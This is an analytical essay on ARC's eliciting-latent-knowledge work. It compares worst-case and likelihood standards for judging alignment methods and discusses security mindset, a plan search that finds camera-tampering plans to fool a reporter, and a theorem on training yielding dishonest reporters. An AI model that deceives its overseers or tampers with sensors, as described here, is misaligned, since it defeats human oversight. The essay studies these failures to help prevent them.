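The example makes it harder for a builder to claim that the breaker's story contains a hidden contradiction. It isn't a proof, since the growth rates are partly assumed and Christiano and colleagues conclude only that the translator may be more complex. A builder could deny that the translator has to store each pattern cell by cell. A few facts about how an E moves might be enough to identify the pattern by search, which would lower T but require more computation.

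No one could run this predictor as written, because a single block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 2^1,000,000 possible states. A real predictor would have to approximate, and the example doesn't show how complex the translator would be then. By the strict standard this hardly matters, since the breaker can supply an approximation if the builder asks for one. By the likelihood standard, the example is mainly useful for identifying what to measure, which is whether definitions of human concepts grow faster than a model of the human as the predictor becomes more detailed.

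## The security argument for counting unlikely failures

Christiano rejects a method if it would fail for a network that thinks in quantum fields or in cells of the Game of Life, even though nobody expects a trained network to think that way. He explained why in *My research methodology* (2021), which he wrote before ARC's report. Most of his reasons don't depend on the strange cases being likely. Some concern what makes research fast, and others resemble the reasons security experts give for fixing holes that nobody has exploited yet. But security experts face attackers who search for holes, and it isn't obvious that anything in AI training plays that role.

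### Why Christiano works from single stories of failure

Christiano wants to avoid AI systems that strategically deceive people and resist correction. Most methods for preventing this rely on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow, and nobody knows those facts for future networks. So he looks for a competitive training method for which he can't tell any plausible story that ends in such a failure. He admits this is a much higher bar and may be impossible to meet. Some researchers think most worst-case assumptions do make the task impossible. But he thinks the higher bar could make the research easier.

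One reason is speed. Predicting how a method will behave in practice takes a lot of work, while a single story of failure is enough to reject it. A commenter on the essay compared this to a technique that computer scientists use to write programs automatically. The goal is a method that is safe in every plausible world, and searching for one directly is hard because each candidate has to face every world. The technique breaks the search into smaller ones:

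1. Choose a method and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which the method fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that world to the list and look for a method that works in every world on it.
4. Return to step 2 with the new method.

Step 2 deals with only one method and step 3 with only a short list of worlds, so nobody has to think about all methods and all worlds together.

Another reader doubted that this would save much time. One plausible failure story is enough to reject a method, but accepting a method requires knowing that every such story fails, which seems to require understanding how the method behaves after all. Christiano replied that researchers can move quickly until failure stories become hard to think of, and that they are still far from that point. Once there, they would try to explain why no failure story is possible. His answer is reasonable, but it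 only shows that researchers can reject bad methods quickly. They can only report that they haven't thought of a failure story, whereas a computer running the procedure on a small problem can check every world in step 2.

The strict standard also lets researchers work with toy cases, because a method that has to work everywhere has to work in simple and extreme situations that people can analyse on paper. The same reader worried that a method could handle the toy cases and then fail in practice. Failing a toy case counts against a method under the strict standard, but someone who holds the likelihood standard needs a separate reason to think that such a failure makes failure in a real network more likely.

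Christiano's remaining reason is that a method that passed would have a good chance of working even if we don't know what future AI will look like. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards. For example, a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail quickly once they become superhuman in important areas, with little warning and little time to invent a replacement. This is a good reason to want a method that works for a wide range of networks, but it doesn't establish how wide the range has to be.

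### Simple models and messy ones

In his essay, Christiano addresses the objection that his stories "involve very unrealistic learned models", such as networks that simulate low-level physics or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. He agrees that a neural network wouldn't learn to do either in practice.

But he expects powerful networks to take steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence and modelling physics, among others. If a method can't handle a model that takes only these steps, he doubts that it will handle one that mixes them with messier steps. He hasn't seen any method that works *because* a model is complex. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a given helpful property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in every part.

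So it matters whether a method needs only one good part or needs every part to be good. Suppose each part of a network independently has a 5% chance of being easy to read. The chance that at least one part is readable is 40% with 10 parts and above 99% with 100, while the chance that all are readable is negligible in both cases. A method that only has to find one readable feature that tracks the diamond could therefore do better on a messy network than on a simple one. Christiano and colleagues agree that getting an answer is relatively straightforward if a single neuron holds it, although developers might mistakenly pick a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond". Messiness doesn't help a method that has to rule out hidden trouble everywhere.

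The simple-cognition argument is also stronger for test cases built from reasoning that real networks will probably do, such as something like inference in a Bayes net. It gives much less support to a case in which a network does only low-level physics.

Christiano tested one method with a story about an AI that models the world as atoms and predicts people's behaviour by simulating their atoms. He found that the story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then changed the story so that the AI reasons about some things in a rough, high-level way but still uses concepts that are lower-level than ours, or simply alien. The method had the same difficulty with this more realistic AI, which is better evidence against the method than the original story was.

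He requires these simple models to be very capable, and considers a story implausible if its model is too weak to understand roughly what people want. He also accepts that a method could work for simple cognition and fail for complex cognition. He would then start with the simple kind and move on to the complex kind.

Developers care about when a method fails as well as whether it does. In ARC's caricature, a messy AI could grow a thousand times larger than a pure Bayes net before the method broke down. If, for illustration, the largest networks grew tenfold every two years, the method would work for six years longer with the messy AI. Under the strict standard, those years don't count in the method's favor. But Christiano and colleagues mention people who hope that weaker AI systems, trained with imperfect methods, will help solve the problem for stronger ones, and six years might be enough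 time for that.

### Security mindset

Engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security experts can't help noticing how to make them fail. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, illustrates this habit in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with an ant farm that he and a friend once opened. They found a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote down.

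Yudkowsky thinks this is only the easier half of the skill. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he calls it "ordinary paranoia". A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines somebody stealing the file of users' passwords, and so encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The programmer could encrypt that key too, and go on until there were seven keys in seven places. But an attacker who can get the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so the other five add little.

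The deeper skill is to stop assuming that nobody can read the disk. The system can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still has no password to type in. The programmer should still protect the file, but the argument that the system is safe no longer depends on that protection.

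Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI. He once discussed a system that would measure how fast an AI was improving, in case it had a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. When the other person said such fast improvement was unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that designers shouldn't have to guess the speed. They should build a system that stops after a certain amount of improvement and waits for a programmer's approval, which would be safe at any speed if it worked as intended. ARC likewise wants to avoid relying on guesses about how future networks think.

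In this way of thinking, unlikely failures matter regardless of their probability. Companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank account details. In MIRI's dialogue, the security professional cares more that the companies were wrong about where replies went than about how likely anyone was to register the domain, which an ordinary paranoid might ask. Once a belief like that turns out to be false, nobody knows what else depended on it. For the same reason, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat every bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole.

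An unlikely counterexample can refute a builder's argument. Suppose the builder says that a complexity penalty works because translating the predictor's concepts is always simpler than simulating a person. One possible predictor for which translation is more complex would prove the builder wrong, even if no one ever trains it. But if the builder claimed only that translation is simpler for any predictor whose concepts are close enough to ours, a predictor with very different concepts wouldn't refute the claim. Yudkowsky wants a safety argument to rest on few assumptions, but he also says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. So security mindset gives builders a reason to state their assumptions and distrust them, but it doesn't require a method that makes no assumptions.

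ARC compares its approach with Yudkowsky's earlier piece, *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* (Arbital, 2015). The piece concerns AI systems that behave well only up to some level of ability. In some cases, the AI doesn't form any bad intention before reaching that level, so inspecting it earlier wouldn't reveal the problem. People who wait for evidence would see such a problem too late, so they would need theory to foresee it. Yudkowsky expected critics to call this too pessimistic and cut off from reality. He answered that people, including prestigious ones, are on record as being far too optimistic.

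Christiano and colleagues say they are less interested in the philosophy behind this approach than in how to do research from day to day. They use failure stories to find out whether an idea works, as a mathematician uses proofs or a scientist uses experiments. They don't claim that anyone must work this way to align powerful AI, and a research habit can be useful even if it sometimes discards a method that would have worked.

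Security experts give little credit for imagined attacks. In the discussion around *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a forum post, one writer quotes the rule that people earn status only after they demonstrate a failure, ideally in a real product and at least in a toy program. The writer complains that people have demonstrated hardly any of the supposed failures of alignment methods. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites computer security to support an untested failure story, but it is weaker against the stories that matter most to ARC, which involve models much more capable than those available when it wrote its report.

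### The comparison with cryptography

Computer scientists often study how an algorithm does on the worst possible input. For an algorithm that works on networks of points and lines, they might try two dense clusters with only two lines between them, a network they can specify completely. Christiano concedes that nobody can completely specify a story about an AI in the world, because too much is going on, and that their sense of what counts as a hard case is therefore better grounded than his.

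Christiano sees a closer parallel in the early days of modern cryptography, when, he says, the method could be described as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. These stories only gradually turned into exact definitions like semantic security, which means roughly that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form except its length. He hopes that stories about AI failures are leading to some equally precise problem.

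Cryptographers also make pessimistic assumptions to simplify their work. They assume that an eavesdropper reads everything two people send each other, though usually nobody does. A code that is secure under this assumption is also secure when the eavesdropper catches only some of the messages. If no code is secure under it, they learn that people must protect the channel in some other way. Alignment researchers can likewise assume that they have no tools for reading a network's internal workings, and look for a method that works without such tools. They don't have to believe the assumption, and they can drop it if it makes the problem impossible.

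Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, asked Christiano in the comments why the analogy didn't make him much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. A security proof shows that an attack is impossible, or as hard as some well-studied problem, given a mathematical model of the system and the attacker. Dai linked to an article about practical systems that had problems despite such proofs. If cryptographers make mistakes even with precise definitions, people with only a vague idea of a "plausible story" might do worse.

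Christiano said he wasn't sure and might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases of analyses going wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But in his experience, theorists can usually describe hypothetical attacks on a practical system without much trouble, and the attacks remain possible because people don't prioritize security enough. He strongly expected that somebody had described attacks on the systems in Dai's article before anyone built them, at least if the systems had received any formal scrutiny.

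He proposed a test using SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. One could compare a published security proof with a modern version of the software and check whether the proof misses any important weakness. He guessed that people already knew of one. If they didn't, he thought an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort. He had only skimmed the paper, so this was a prediction.

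If Christiano is right, the record of security proofs is less discouraging for the breaker, since people who look for holes tend to find them. The record still gives reason to doubt that a method is safe just because it has won ARC's game. Proofs fail in practice when an attack falls outside the model, and ARC leaves mistaken labels, learned optimizers and hints between copies outside its game for now. Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety, but he hopes for convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a failure story. Tests would follow, including inputs designed to make the system fail and training runs that researchers deliberately make as unfavourable as they can.

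He also mentioned an important difference between the two fields. Cryptographers defend a system against attackers who already exist, whereas alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an attacker.

### Other reasons to plan for the worst

One argument for taking unlikely failures seriously that doesn't depend on an attacker is that many small risks can add up. A terrorist probably won't get a job labelling training data and poison the labels, but there may be a hundred other scenarios that are about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63%, so it could be worth having somebody work through the list. But this argument depends on the probabilities. If each scenario had a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one would be about one in 10,000.

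Another argument is that effort does the most good when success and failure are about equally likely. Suppose the chance of success, P, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people make progress on safety. The slope of the curve is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. A little extra progress therefore raises P about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks that AI will probably turn out fine should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, because the chance of success in those is closer to 50%.

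For a pessimist, the same argument supports the opposite conclusion. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to his dialogue, an investor wants advice for a careless drone company. The security professional puts the odds at a million to one against the company building a secure system. Good advice might improve the odds to 200,000 to one against, but the chance of success would still be practically zero. She would rather help a project that already had a 15% chance.

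People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans, and a habit of assuming the worst may correct for this. But that is a reason to raise one's estimate of the chance of failure, perhaps by a lot, rather than to ignore the estimate.

### Gradient descent is not an attacker

A calculation in MIRI's first dialogue shows why rare flaws matter when a program has an attacker. A program that receives one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Even if the program received a billion random inputs every second, it wouldn't receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. If the attacker is skilled enough, we therefore need to know whether the program has any flaws, and not just how common they are, as we would with random inputs.

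The strict standard treats predictors as if an attacker chose them. Let p(m) be the probability that training produces the predictor m. Let F(m) be 1 if the proposed method gives us a lying reporter for that predictor and 0 if it doesn't. The two standards then look at different quantities:

- **Strict standard:** the maximum of F(m) over all possible predictors
- **Likelihood standard:** the sum of p(m) × F(m) over all possible predictors

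Suppose one method fails for predictors with a combined probability of one in a million, and another fails for predictors with a combined probability of one half. The maximum is 1 for both methods, but the sum is 0.000001 for the first and 0.5 for the second. This difference wouldn't matter if an enemy could choose the predictor, because they would pick a bad one in both cases. But the predictor comes from gradient descent, which doesn't pick predictors for being harmful, and a dangerous predictor can't do any harm if training never produces it.

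The big advantage of the maximum is that the sum can never exceed it. A method whose maximum is 0 is therefore safe whatever the probabilities are, which is Christiano's point about not having to know what future networks will learn. This makes passing the strict standard a very good reason to trust a method. But a maximum of 1 is compatible with almost any sum, so failing the standard is a poor reason to think a method is dangerous.

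Yudkowsky might object that gradient descent doesn't have to be an enemy for this argument to apply. In his dialogue, the "optimization" part matters more than the "adversary" part, meaning that some force systematically selects for particular outcomes. Gradient descent selects for low error, so mistaken labels favour the human simulator. Even if only one in a billion of the reporters a network could implement were human simulators, training could still find one.

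This correction is important, but it is about the probabilities. To work out p(m), or the chance of a bad reporter, we need to ask what training rewards, rather than count the possibilities and assume that training picks one at random. If training rewards dishonest reporters, they are likely, and the likelihood standard counts them too. Training rewards the predictor for accurately forecasting what the camera will show, not for using concepts that are hard to translate into ours. Such concepts may give better forecasts, as ARC fears, but that is again a claim about what training is likely to produce.

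If training produced a model that worked against its developers, the model would look for actions whose dangers its overseers would miss, so blocking most of its options might achieve very little. This is a reason to assume the worst about what such a model would do, but the chance of getting one still depends on the training.

### What a search over plans does to a rare mistake

The SmartVault's search over plans can act like an attacker even if every model in the system is harmless. If the owner rejects plans when the reporter indicates that the diamond is gone, a plan can score well by protecting the diamond or by fooling both the camera and the reporter.

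Suppose the predictor and reporter are fixed, and one plan in a million fools the reporter. In a test on 1,000 random plans, the reporter would probably make no mistakes. The table shows what happens as the search covers more plans, assuming it draws them independently at random.

| Plans in the search | Expected number that fool the reporter | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
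| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

A search through a billion plans will find about a thousand that fool the reporter, but the system may not choose one of them. If a million honest plans tied with them for the top score and the system chose among them all at random, it would choose a plan that fools the reporter only about 0.1% of the time.

But the search is likely to favour the fooling plans, because a plan that controls the picture can show the owner whatever they would most like to see, while an honest plan can only show what is really in the vault. Christiano writes that when a planner hacks its cameras, the fiction "can look much better than the actual possible futures". If even one fooling plan scores higher than every honest plan, a search that finds it will choose it, and the reporter's error rate of one in a million becomes a failure rate of nearly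 100%.

A search of this size has at most a 1% chance of finding a fooling plan only if no more than about one plan in 100 billion can fool the reporter. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing random plans. Real systems may be even harder to protect. Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining a brute-force search for simplicity, but say a more interesting system would use trained networks to guide the search. A guided search could reach the fooling plans after trying far fewer than a billion.

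Using several reporters could help. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train varied reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. If two reporters made independent mistakes, each on one plan in a million, only one plan in a trillion would fool both. A search through a billion plans would then have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. But this has the same weakness as the seven hidden keys. If both reporters simulate a person, a plan that fools one will probably fool the other, so developers need to train the reporters differently.

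The search therefore supports part of the strict standard. A builder can't dismiss a failure because it happens only for very unusual plans, since the system is looking for plans with unusually good scores. But developers train a predictor once, or perhaps a few times, and then use it to search through an enormous number of plans. If training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a predictor for which the method fails, searching through more plans doesn't increase that chance.

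We can combine the two in one formula. Let F(m, x) be 1 if the plan x fools the reporter that the method produces for predictor m, and 0 otherwise. If the search always chooses a fooling plan when it finds one, the risk is:

Sum over predictors m of p(m) × (maximum of F(m, x) over the plans x in the search)

Suppose that for 99% of the predictors training might produce, no plan fools the reporter, and for the other 1%, one plan in a million does. A random plan with a random predictor has a one in 100 million chance of fooling the reporter, so the method looks extremely safe. A search through a billion plans raises the risk to about 1%. The strict standard also takes the maximum over predictors, so it rejects the method. Developers would be badly wrong to rely on the one in 100 million figure, but they would also lose useful information if they couldn't distinguish this method from one that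 fails for every predictor.

ARC's counterexamples include both kinds of failure. An attack that uses a fact about transistors that no person knows may be extremely rare among possible plans, but a powerful search could still find it, so its rarity does little to reduce the risk. By contrast, no search is aimed at finding a predictor that represents a room only as quantum fields, so if training would almost never produce one, the risk from it is small.

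## The charge that no method could pass

In ARC's game, the builder commits to a training method before the breaker chooses a predictor. The breaker can defeat a penalty on complexity with a predictor whose concepts take a lot of explaining, and a penalty on running time with a predictor so large that even quick steps add up. Critics suspect that the breaker can defeat any method this way, by describing a predictor that lacks whatever the method relies on. If they are right, good and bad methods all fail under ARC's rule, and developers learn nothing from the results.

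A machine-learning researcher whose doctoral thesis dealt with worst-case assumptions made this argument informally in an online discussion of AI safety. The researcher expected most such assumptions to make the problem unsolvable, and pointed to the no-free-lunch theorem from learning theory. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues added a formal theorem about eliciting latent knowledge itself, but neither theorem is enough to prove the charge.

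### Learning with no assumptions

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if an algorithm does unusually well on one class of problems, this is offset by worse performance on another class. The SmartVault can illustrate a related theorem about learning from examples.

Suppose people have labelled every plan they understand, and three plans are left that they don't. If we assume nothing about how the hard plans relate to the easy ones, the diamond might be safe or gone after each of the three, which makes eight possibilities. Take a reporter that answers "safe, safe, gone". Each answer is right in four of the eight possibilities, so the reporter gets an average of 1.5 right out of three. The same is true of any other set of answers, so a reporter that learned from a million labelled plans does no better on average than one that ignored them.

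For any fixed set of three answers, there is a possibility in which all of them are wrong, but a reporter that answers by flipping a coin can expect to get 1.5 right in every possibility. Someone who judged reporters only by their worst expected score would therefore prefer the coin-flipping reporter to one that had learned something. Critics fear that the strict standard is useless in the same way.

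ARC, however, allows learning to rely on assumptions. Christiano and colleagues suspect that checking a reporter's answers for consistency won't expose a dishonest one, because it can always find a consistent story. Otherwise, consistency would be enough to establish the truth. They think choosing between consistent stories requires an inductive bias, such as expecting simple models that have worked so far to keep working. They also exclude the banana reporter, which answers correctly until an arbitrary date. The no-free-lunch argument gives such arbitrary patterns as much weight as sensible ones, so a breaker who follows ARC's rule can't use the full argument.

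The argument also leaves out the predictor. In the example, the reporter has no information about the three hard plans except what the easy ones suggest, but a real reporter has access to what the predictor computes for each hard plan. Suppose the predictor keeps two numbers. One is 1 when the diamond is in the room, and the other is 1 when the footage shows a diamond. They agree on every easy plan, so the labels don't determine which number the reporter should read. A breaker might say that whichever number the reporter reads, it would fail on a predictor with the two swapped.

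But the predictor uses the first number, along with what it knows about tampering, to work out what the footage will show, whereas it can get the second from the finished footage. A method could look for this difference. The breaker might then succeed in describing a predictor in which the difference is misleading, but that would take an argument about how predictors work, which the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't provide.

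### Accuracy, regret and honesty

Another participant in the discussion replied that some goals, such as low regret, are achievable in the worst case even though accurate prediction isn't. A method's regret is the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best of some set of alternatives.

Suppose that ten forecasters predict each morning whether it will rain, and you then make your own prediction. You can't guarantee accuracy, because the weather might follow no pattern. But you can give each forecaster a weight, lower it whenever they are wrong, and each day follow one forecaster chosen at random in proportion to the weights. If you lower the weights at the right rate, your expected regret, meaning the number of extra mistakes you make compared with the best forecaster, is at most √(T × ln N / 2) after T days with N forecasters, whatever the weather does. With ten forecasters,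 this limit is about 34 extra mistakes in 1,000 days and 107 in 10,000 days, so it falls from 3.4% of days to 1.1%.

This guarantee is relative. If the best forecaster is wrong half the time, you can be wrong slightly more than half the time and still have low regret. Honesty is also relative, because it depends on whether an answer matches what the model believes. If the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as safe, an honest reporter will answer "safe". Friedl and colleagues write that honesty is always attainable, even for a system that knows little. Such a system may be unable to give a true answer, but it can always report its best guess.

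The worst case doesn't rule out an honest reporter, but whether training can find one is a harder question, and the comparison with regret is less encouraging there. The method for choosing forecasters works because you see each evening whether it rained. Suppose two forecasters have agreed for 1,000 days, then disagree on each of the next 100, and the same one is right every time. If you see the weather, you can drop whichever forecaster was wrong after the first disagreement, so you make at most one mistake. If you can't see it, you have no evidence about which to follow. Picking one at random each day gives you 50 expected mistakes, and no other rule guarantees a lower expected number regardless of who is right.

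The direct translator and the human simulator are like these two forecasters, and nobody tells the developers what really happened in the vault. Low regret in the worst case requires feedback, which the developers don't have for the questions that matter most. Unlike the listener, though, they have access to the predictor's computation, which is like being able to study how each forecaster arrived at a prediction. Whether that is enough is still an open question. The answer depends on what developers can learn from a model's internals, and the mathematics of regret doesn't settle that.

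In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano gave another reason to expect that some failures are avoidable in the worst case. He imagined opening a malicious compressed file that made his computer record his keystrokes and send them to a stranger. He thought programmers should be able to prevent this however the facts about compression turn out. No program can compress every file, since there are fewer short files than long ones, but a program can fail to compress a file without recording keystrokes. He felt that an AI system searching for ingenious ways to kill him would likewise result from an avoidable design mistake.

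Christiano doesn't feel this way about every kind of failure. He wrote that if he were asked to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" Other commenters objected that an AI system that works against people is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody could yet write down code that avoids it. Christiano agreed that it was in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures. His comparison to a decompression program makes the goal seem less absurd, but programmers write that program's instructions, while a neural network's are produced by gradient descent, so a guarantee about the network needs a different basis.

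### A theorem about training on answers

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to make part of the charge precise. These are Bayes nets in which some variables stand for decisions and others for rewards. An arrow into a decision means that whoever makes the decision can see the variable the arrow comes from.

In the example of a model that judges code, the variables include whether the code is correct, the model's answer, and the engineer's judgment. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the judgment and 0 otherwise. When bugs are obvious, the engineer can see whether the code is correct, so an arrow runs from the code's correctness to the engineer's judgment. When bugs are too subtle to see, this arrow is missing and the engineer has to guess from other evidence. A shift from ordinary code to code with subtle bugs changes the probabilities of some variables.

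They call a system robustly capable on a set of such conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. They define an honest answer as the one that the system itself considers most likely. If Y is the thing in question and P is the probability according to the system's own picture of the world, then the answer y is honest when, for every other possible answer y′:

P(Y = y, given what the system sees) ≥ P(Y = y′, given what the system sees)

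If a model thinks some code is 55% likely to be faulty, "faulty" is the honest answer, just as it would be at 99%. An honest answer can still be false, just as a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes make a wrong call in good faith. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. So it makes sense to reward true answers during training and hope that this produces honesty.

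Their Theorem 5.2 concerns the case where this fails even though the engineer makes no mistakes during training. A system that always matches the engineer then scores as well as an honest one, so if training may produce any system with the top score, it may produce either.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". The theorem applies to training that is "indifferent between robustly capable agents", which the appendix defines unusually. Training is indifferent between two systems if it might produce either, "for all the developers know". In the formal setup, the training algorithm gives only one result for each starting network and dataset, so "might" has to refer to the developers' ignorance.

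In this sense, training can have a strong inductive bias and still be indifferent. Even if only one training run in a million produced the system that matches the engineer, the theorem would apply just as it would if the chance were one in two, unless the developers could prove that the bias ruled that system out. So the theorem assumes there is no inductive bias that developers could rely on, and it shows only that they can't be certain of getting an honest system.

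Theorem 5.1 doesn't assume indifference. It says that every robustly capable system is dishonest if the engineer makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable when the best guess about the engineer's judgment differs from the best guess about the truth. For example, suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of bug at random 30% of the time. The best guess about the engineer's judgment of code with that bug is still "faulty", so an honest model gets the highest expected reward. If the engineer misses the bug 60% of the time, the best guess becomes "correct", and a model has to pass code it knows is faulty to get the highest expected reward.

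This conclusion is stronger, but it applies only to systems with the highest possible reward. If the engineer always approved code with this kind of bug, and 10 of 10,000 pieces of training code contained it, an honest model would still score 99.9%. A penalty on complexity might outweigh the missing 0.1% if honesty were much simpler. Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover a model with this slightly lower reward. ARC's game mostly assumes perfect labels, so Theorem 5.2 is the relevant one for its rule.

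### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's abstract limits the impossibility result to training that uses feedback and "depends only on agent behaviour". This covers many natural methods, including some that use much better labels, but not everything ARC has considered.

| What the developers rely on | Example | Does Theorem 5.2 defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to easy questions | ARC's baseline proposal | Yes |
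| Correct answers to harder questions | A trusted operator writes the labels | Yes, if the operator could still be wrong about other plans |
| A cost besides wrong answers | A penalty on complexity or running time | Only if the developers can't show that the penalty excludes dishonest reporters |
| The model's internal computation | Finding the part that tracks the diamond | No |

Under the strict standard, the theorem is enough to reject any method that relies only on answers, because developers can't exclude the dishonest system it describes. Under the likelihood standard, the theorem shows that a risk exists but not how large it is. Someone who thinks training strongly favors honesty can accept the proof and still use such a method.

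ARC had already reached a similar view by informal argument. After trying to defeat the human simulator with better labels, Christiano and colleagues concluded that they needed "some kind of regularizer or inductive bias" as well. They then spent much of their report on penalties, but the theorem covers penalties only when nobody can show that they work. It therefore confirms that ARC was right to look beyond better data, without showing that the search was futile.

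Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model use the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. They acknowledge this and wonder what honesty would mean for a question about something that has no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

The assumption makes their result stronger in one way. Training on answers can fail even when the model uses exactly our concepts, so the breaker doesn't need a predictor that represents the room as quantum fields. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't support the charge against ARC's rule, which is that the breaker can always find a predictor strange enough to defeat a method. The predictor in the theorem isn't strange, and training fails because two systems give the same answers during training.

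For a method that reads a model's internals, the assumption leaves out the main difficulty. If the model had a variable for the diamond's location and developers could identify it, they could look up its value. With an ontology mismatch, there may be no such variable, and developers would have to work out which combination of the model's concepts corresponds to the diamond. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which try to read what a network computes, could provide better feedback. Their theorem doesn't show whether these methods could work despite such a mismatch, or on a network whose knowledge is hidden cryptographically.

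### ARC's odds of success

ARC never claimed that a method was likely to pass. In a 2021 report with colleagues, Christiano gave "perhaps a 50% chance" that the problem has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance that within a year they would see major progress that changed their picture of the problem. His co-authors had different views.

Earlier that year, in *My research methodology*, he had given similar odds for a broader goal. He saw a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which he couldn't tell any plausible story of the AI deceiving people and resisting correction. Many people told him this was far too optimistic, because any algorithm would surely fail under some conditions.

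He answered with what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he felt he had made a lot of progress since. He wrote that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work at large scale, so he thought alignment might too. He had not yet seen a good reason why it should be impossible.

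Christiano treats these as little more than reasons to try. He wrote that it would be crazy to be confident on such a basis, and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about his approach. He also noted that alignment, unlike ordinary theoretical problems, is stated very imprecisely. Nobody has defined a "plausible story" or listed the facts about the world that a method may rely on. Critics also face this problem, because they can't prove that every method fails until somebody says exactly what the breaker may assume. Friedl and colleagues' theorem gives little reason to lower his odds, since ARC had already stopped expecting success from labels alone.

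He also argued that the search would be worthwhile even if no method could pass. If he kept finding failure stories and ran out of new methods, he would try to combine the stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He called this a second "victory condition", because such an account could show which extra assumptions about the world any working method would need. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that a counterexample cleanly capturing a fundamental difficulty "would itself represent major progress", though they didn't think anyone had found one.

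The charge is that for each method the breaker can find a predictor that defeats it, possibly a different one each time. A fundamental difficulty, by contrast, would be a single case that defeats every method, including combinations of methods. Suppose one method fails only for predictors that represent the world as fields, and another only for those that represent it as rigid bodies. The strict standard rejects both. But if developers could tell which kind of predictor they had, they could use the method that works for it, and this combination would pass.

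Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the end of their report, several of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they could no longer tell whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only many technical problems with particular methods.

This answers part of the charge, because a rule that every method fails can still be useful if the failures lead to a clear explanation. The researcher who raised the no-free-lunch theorem had a similar experience with a contest to build a classifier that no adversarial example could fool. The attempt failed completely, but the researcher still considered it a good use of time. ARC may instead find neither a method that passes nor a single case that defeats them all. It would then have rejected every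 method without being able to explain why they all fail, and developers would still have to choose one.

### Ranking methods by how much they help

One entrant in ARC's prize contest made a more practical objection in a later review of the report. The entrant argued that the aim of alignment research is to reduce the chance of a catastrophe as much as possible, so researchers should rank methods by how much they reduce it instead of rejecting each one after a single counterexample. A method that made an honest reporter 2% more likely would then get some credit. The entrant found ARC's reasons for focusing on the worst case unconvincing and asked what it would do if very powerful AI were two years away and ARC still had no worst-case solution.

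Suppose training can produce four kinds of predictor, and three methods fail for different ones. The numbers are invented.

| The predictor represents the room as | Chance that training produces it | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 40% | Honest | Honest | Lies |
| Molecules | 50% | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Atoms | 9% | Lies | Honest | Honest |
| Fields | 1% | Lies | Lies | Honest |
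| **Total chance of a lying reporter** | | **10%** | **1%** | **40%** |

All three methods fail under the strict standard, but method B is ten times safer than A and forty times safer than C.

ARC could reply that nobody knows the numbers in the second column. That is a serious problem for a developer deciding whether method B is safe enough to use, because 1% could easily turn out to be 20%. But ranking methods often takes much less information. Method B fails only where A also fails, so B is at least as safe as A whatever the probabilities are. Choosing between B and C requires knowing only whether training is more likely to produce a predictor that represents the world as rigid bodies or one that represents it as fields. Few people would find that difficult to judge, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect deep physical mismatches to be common.

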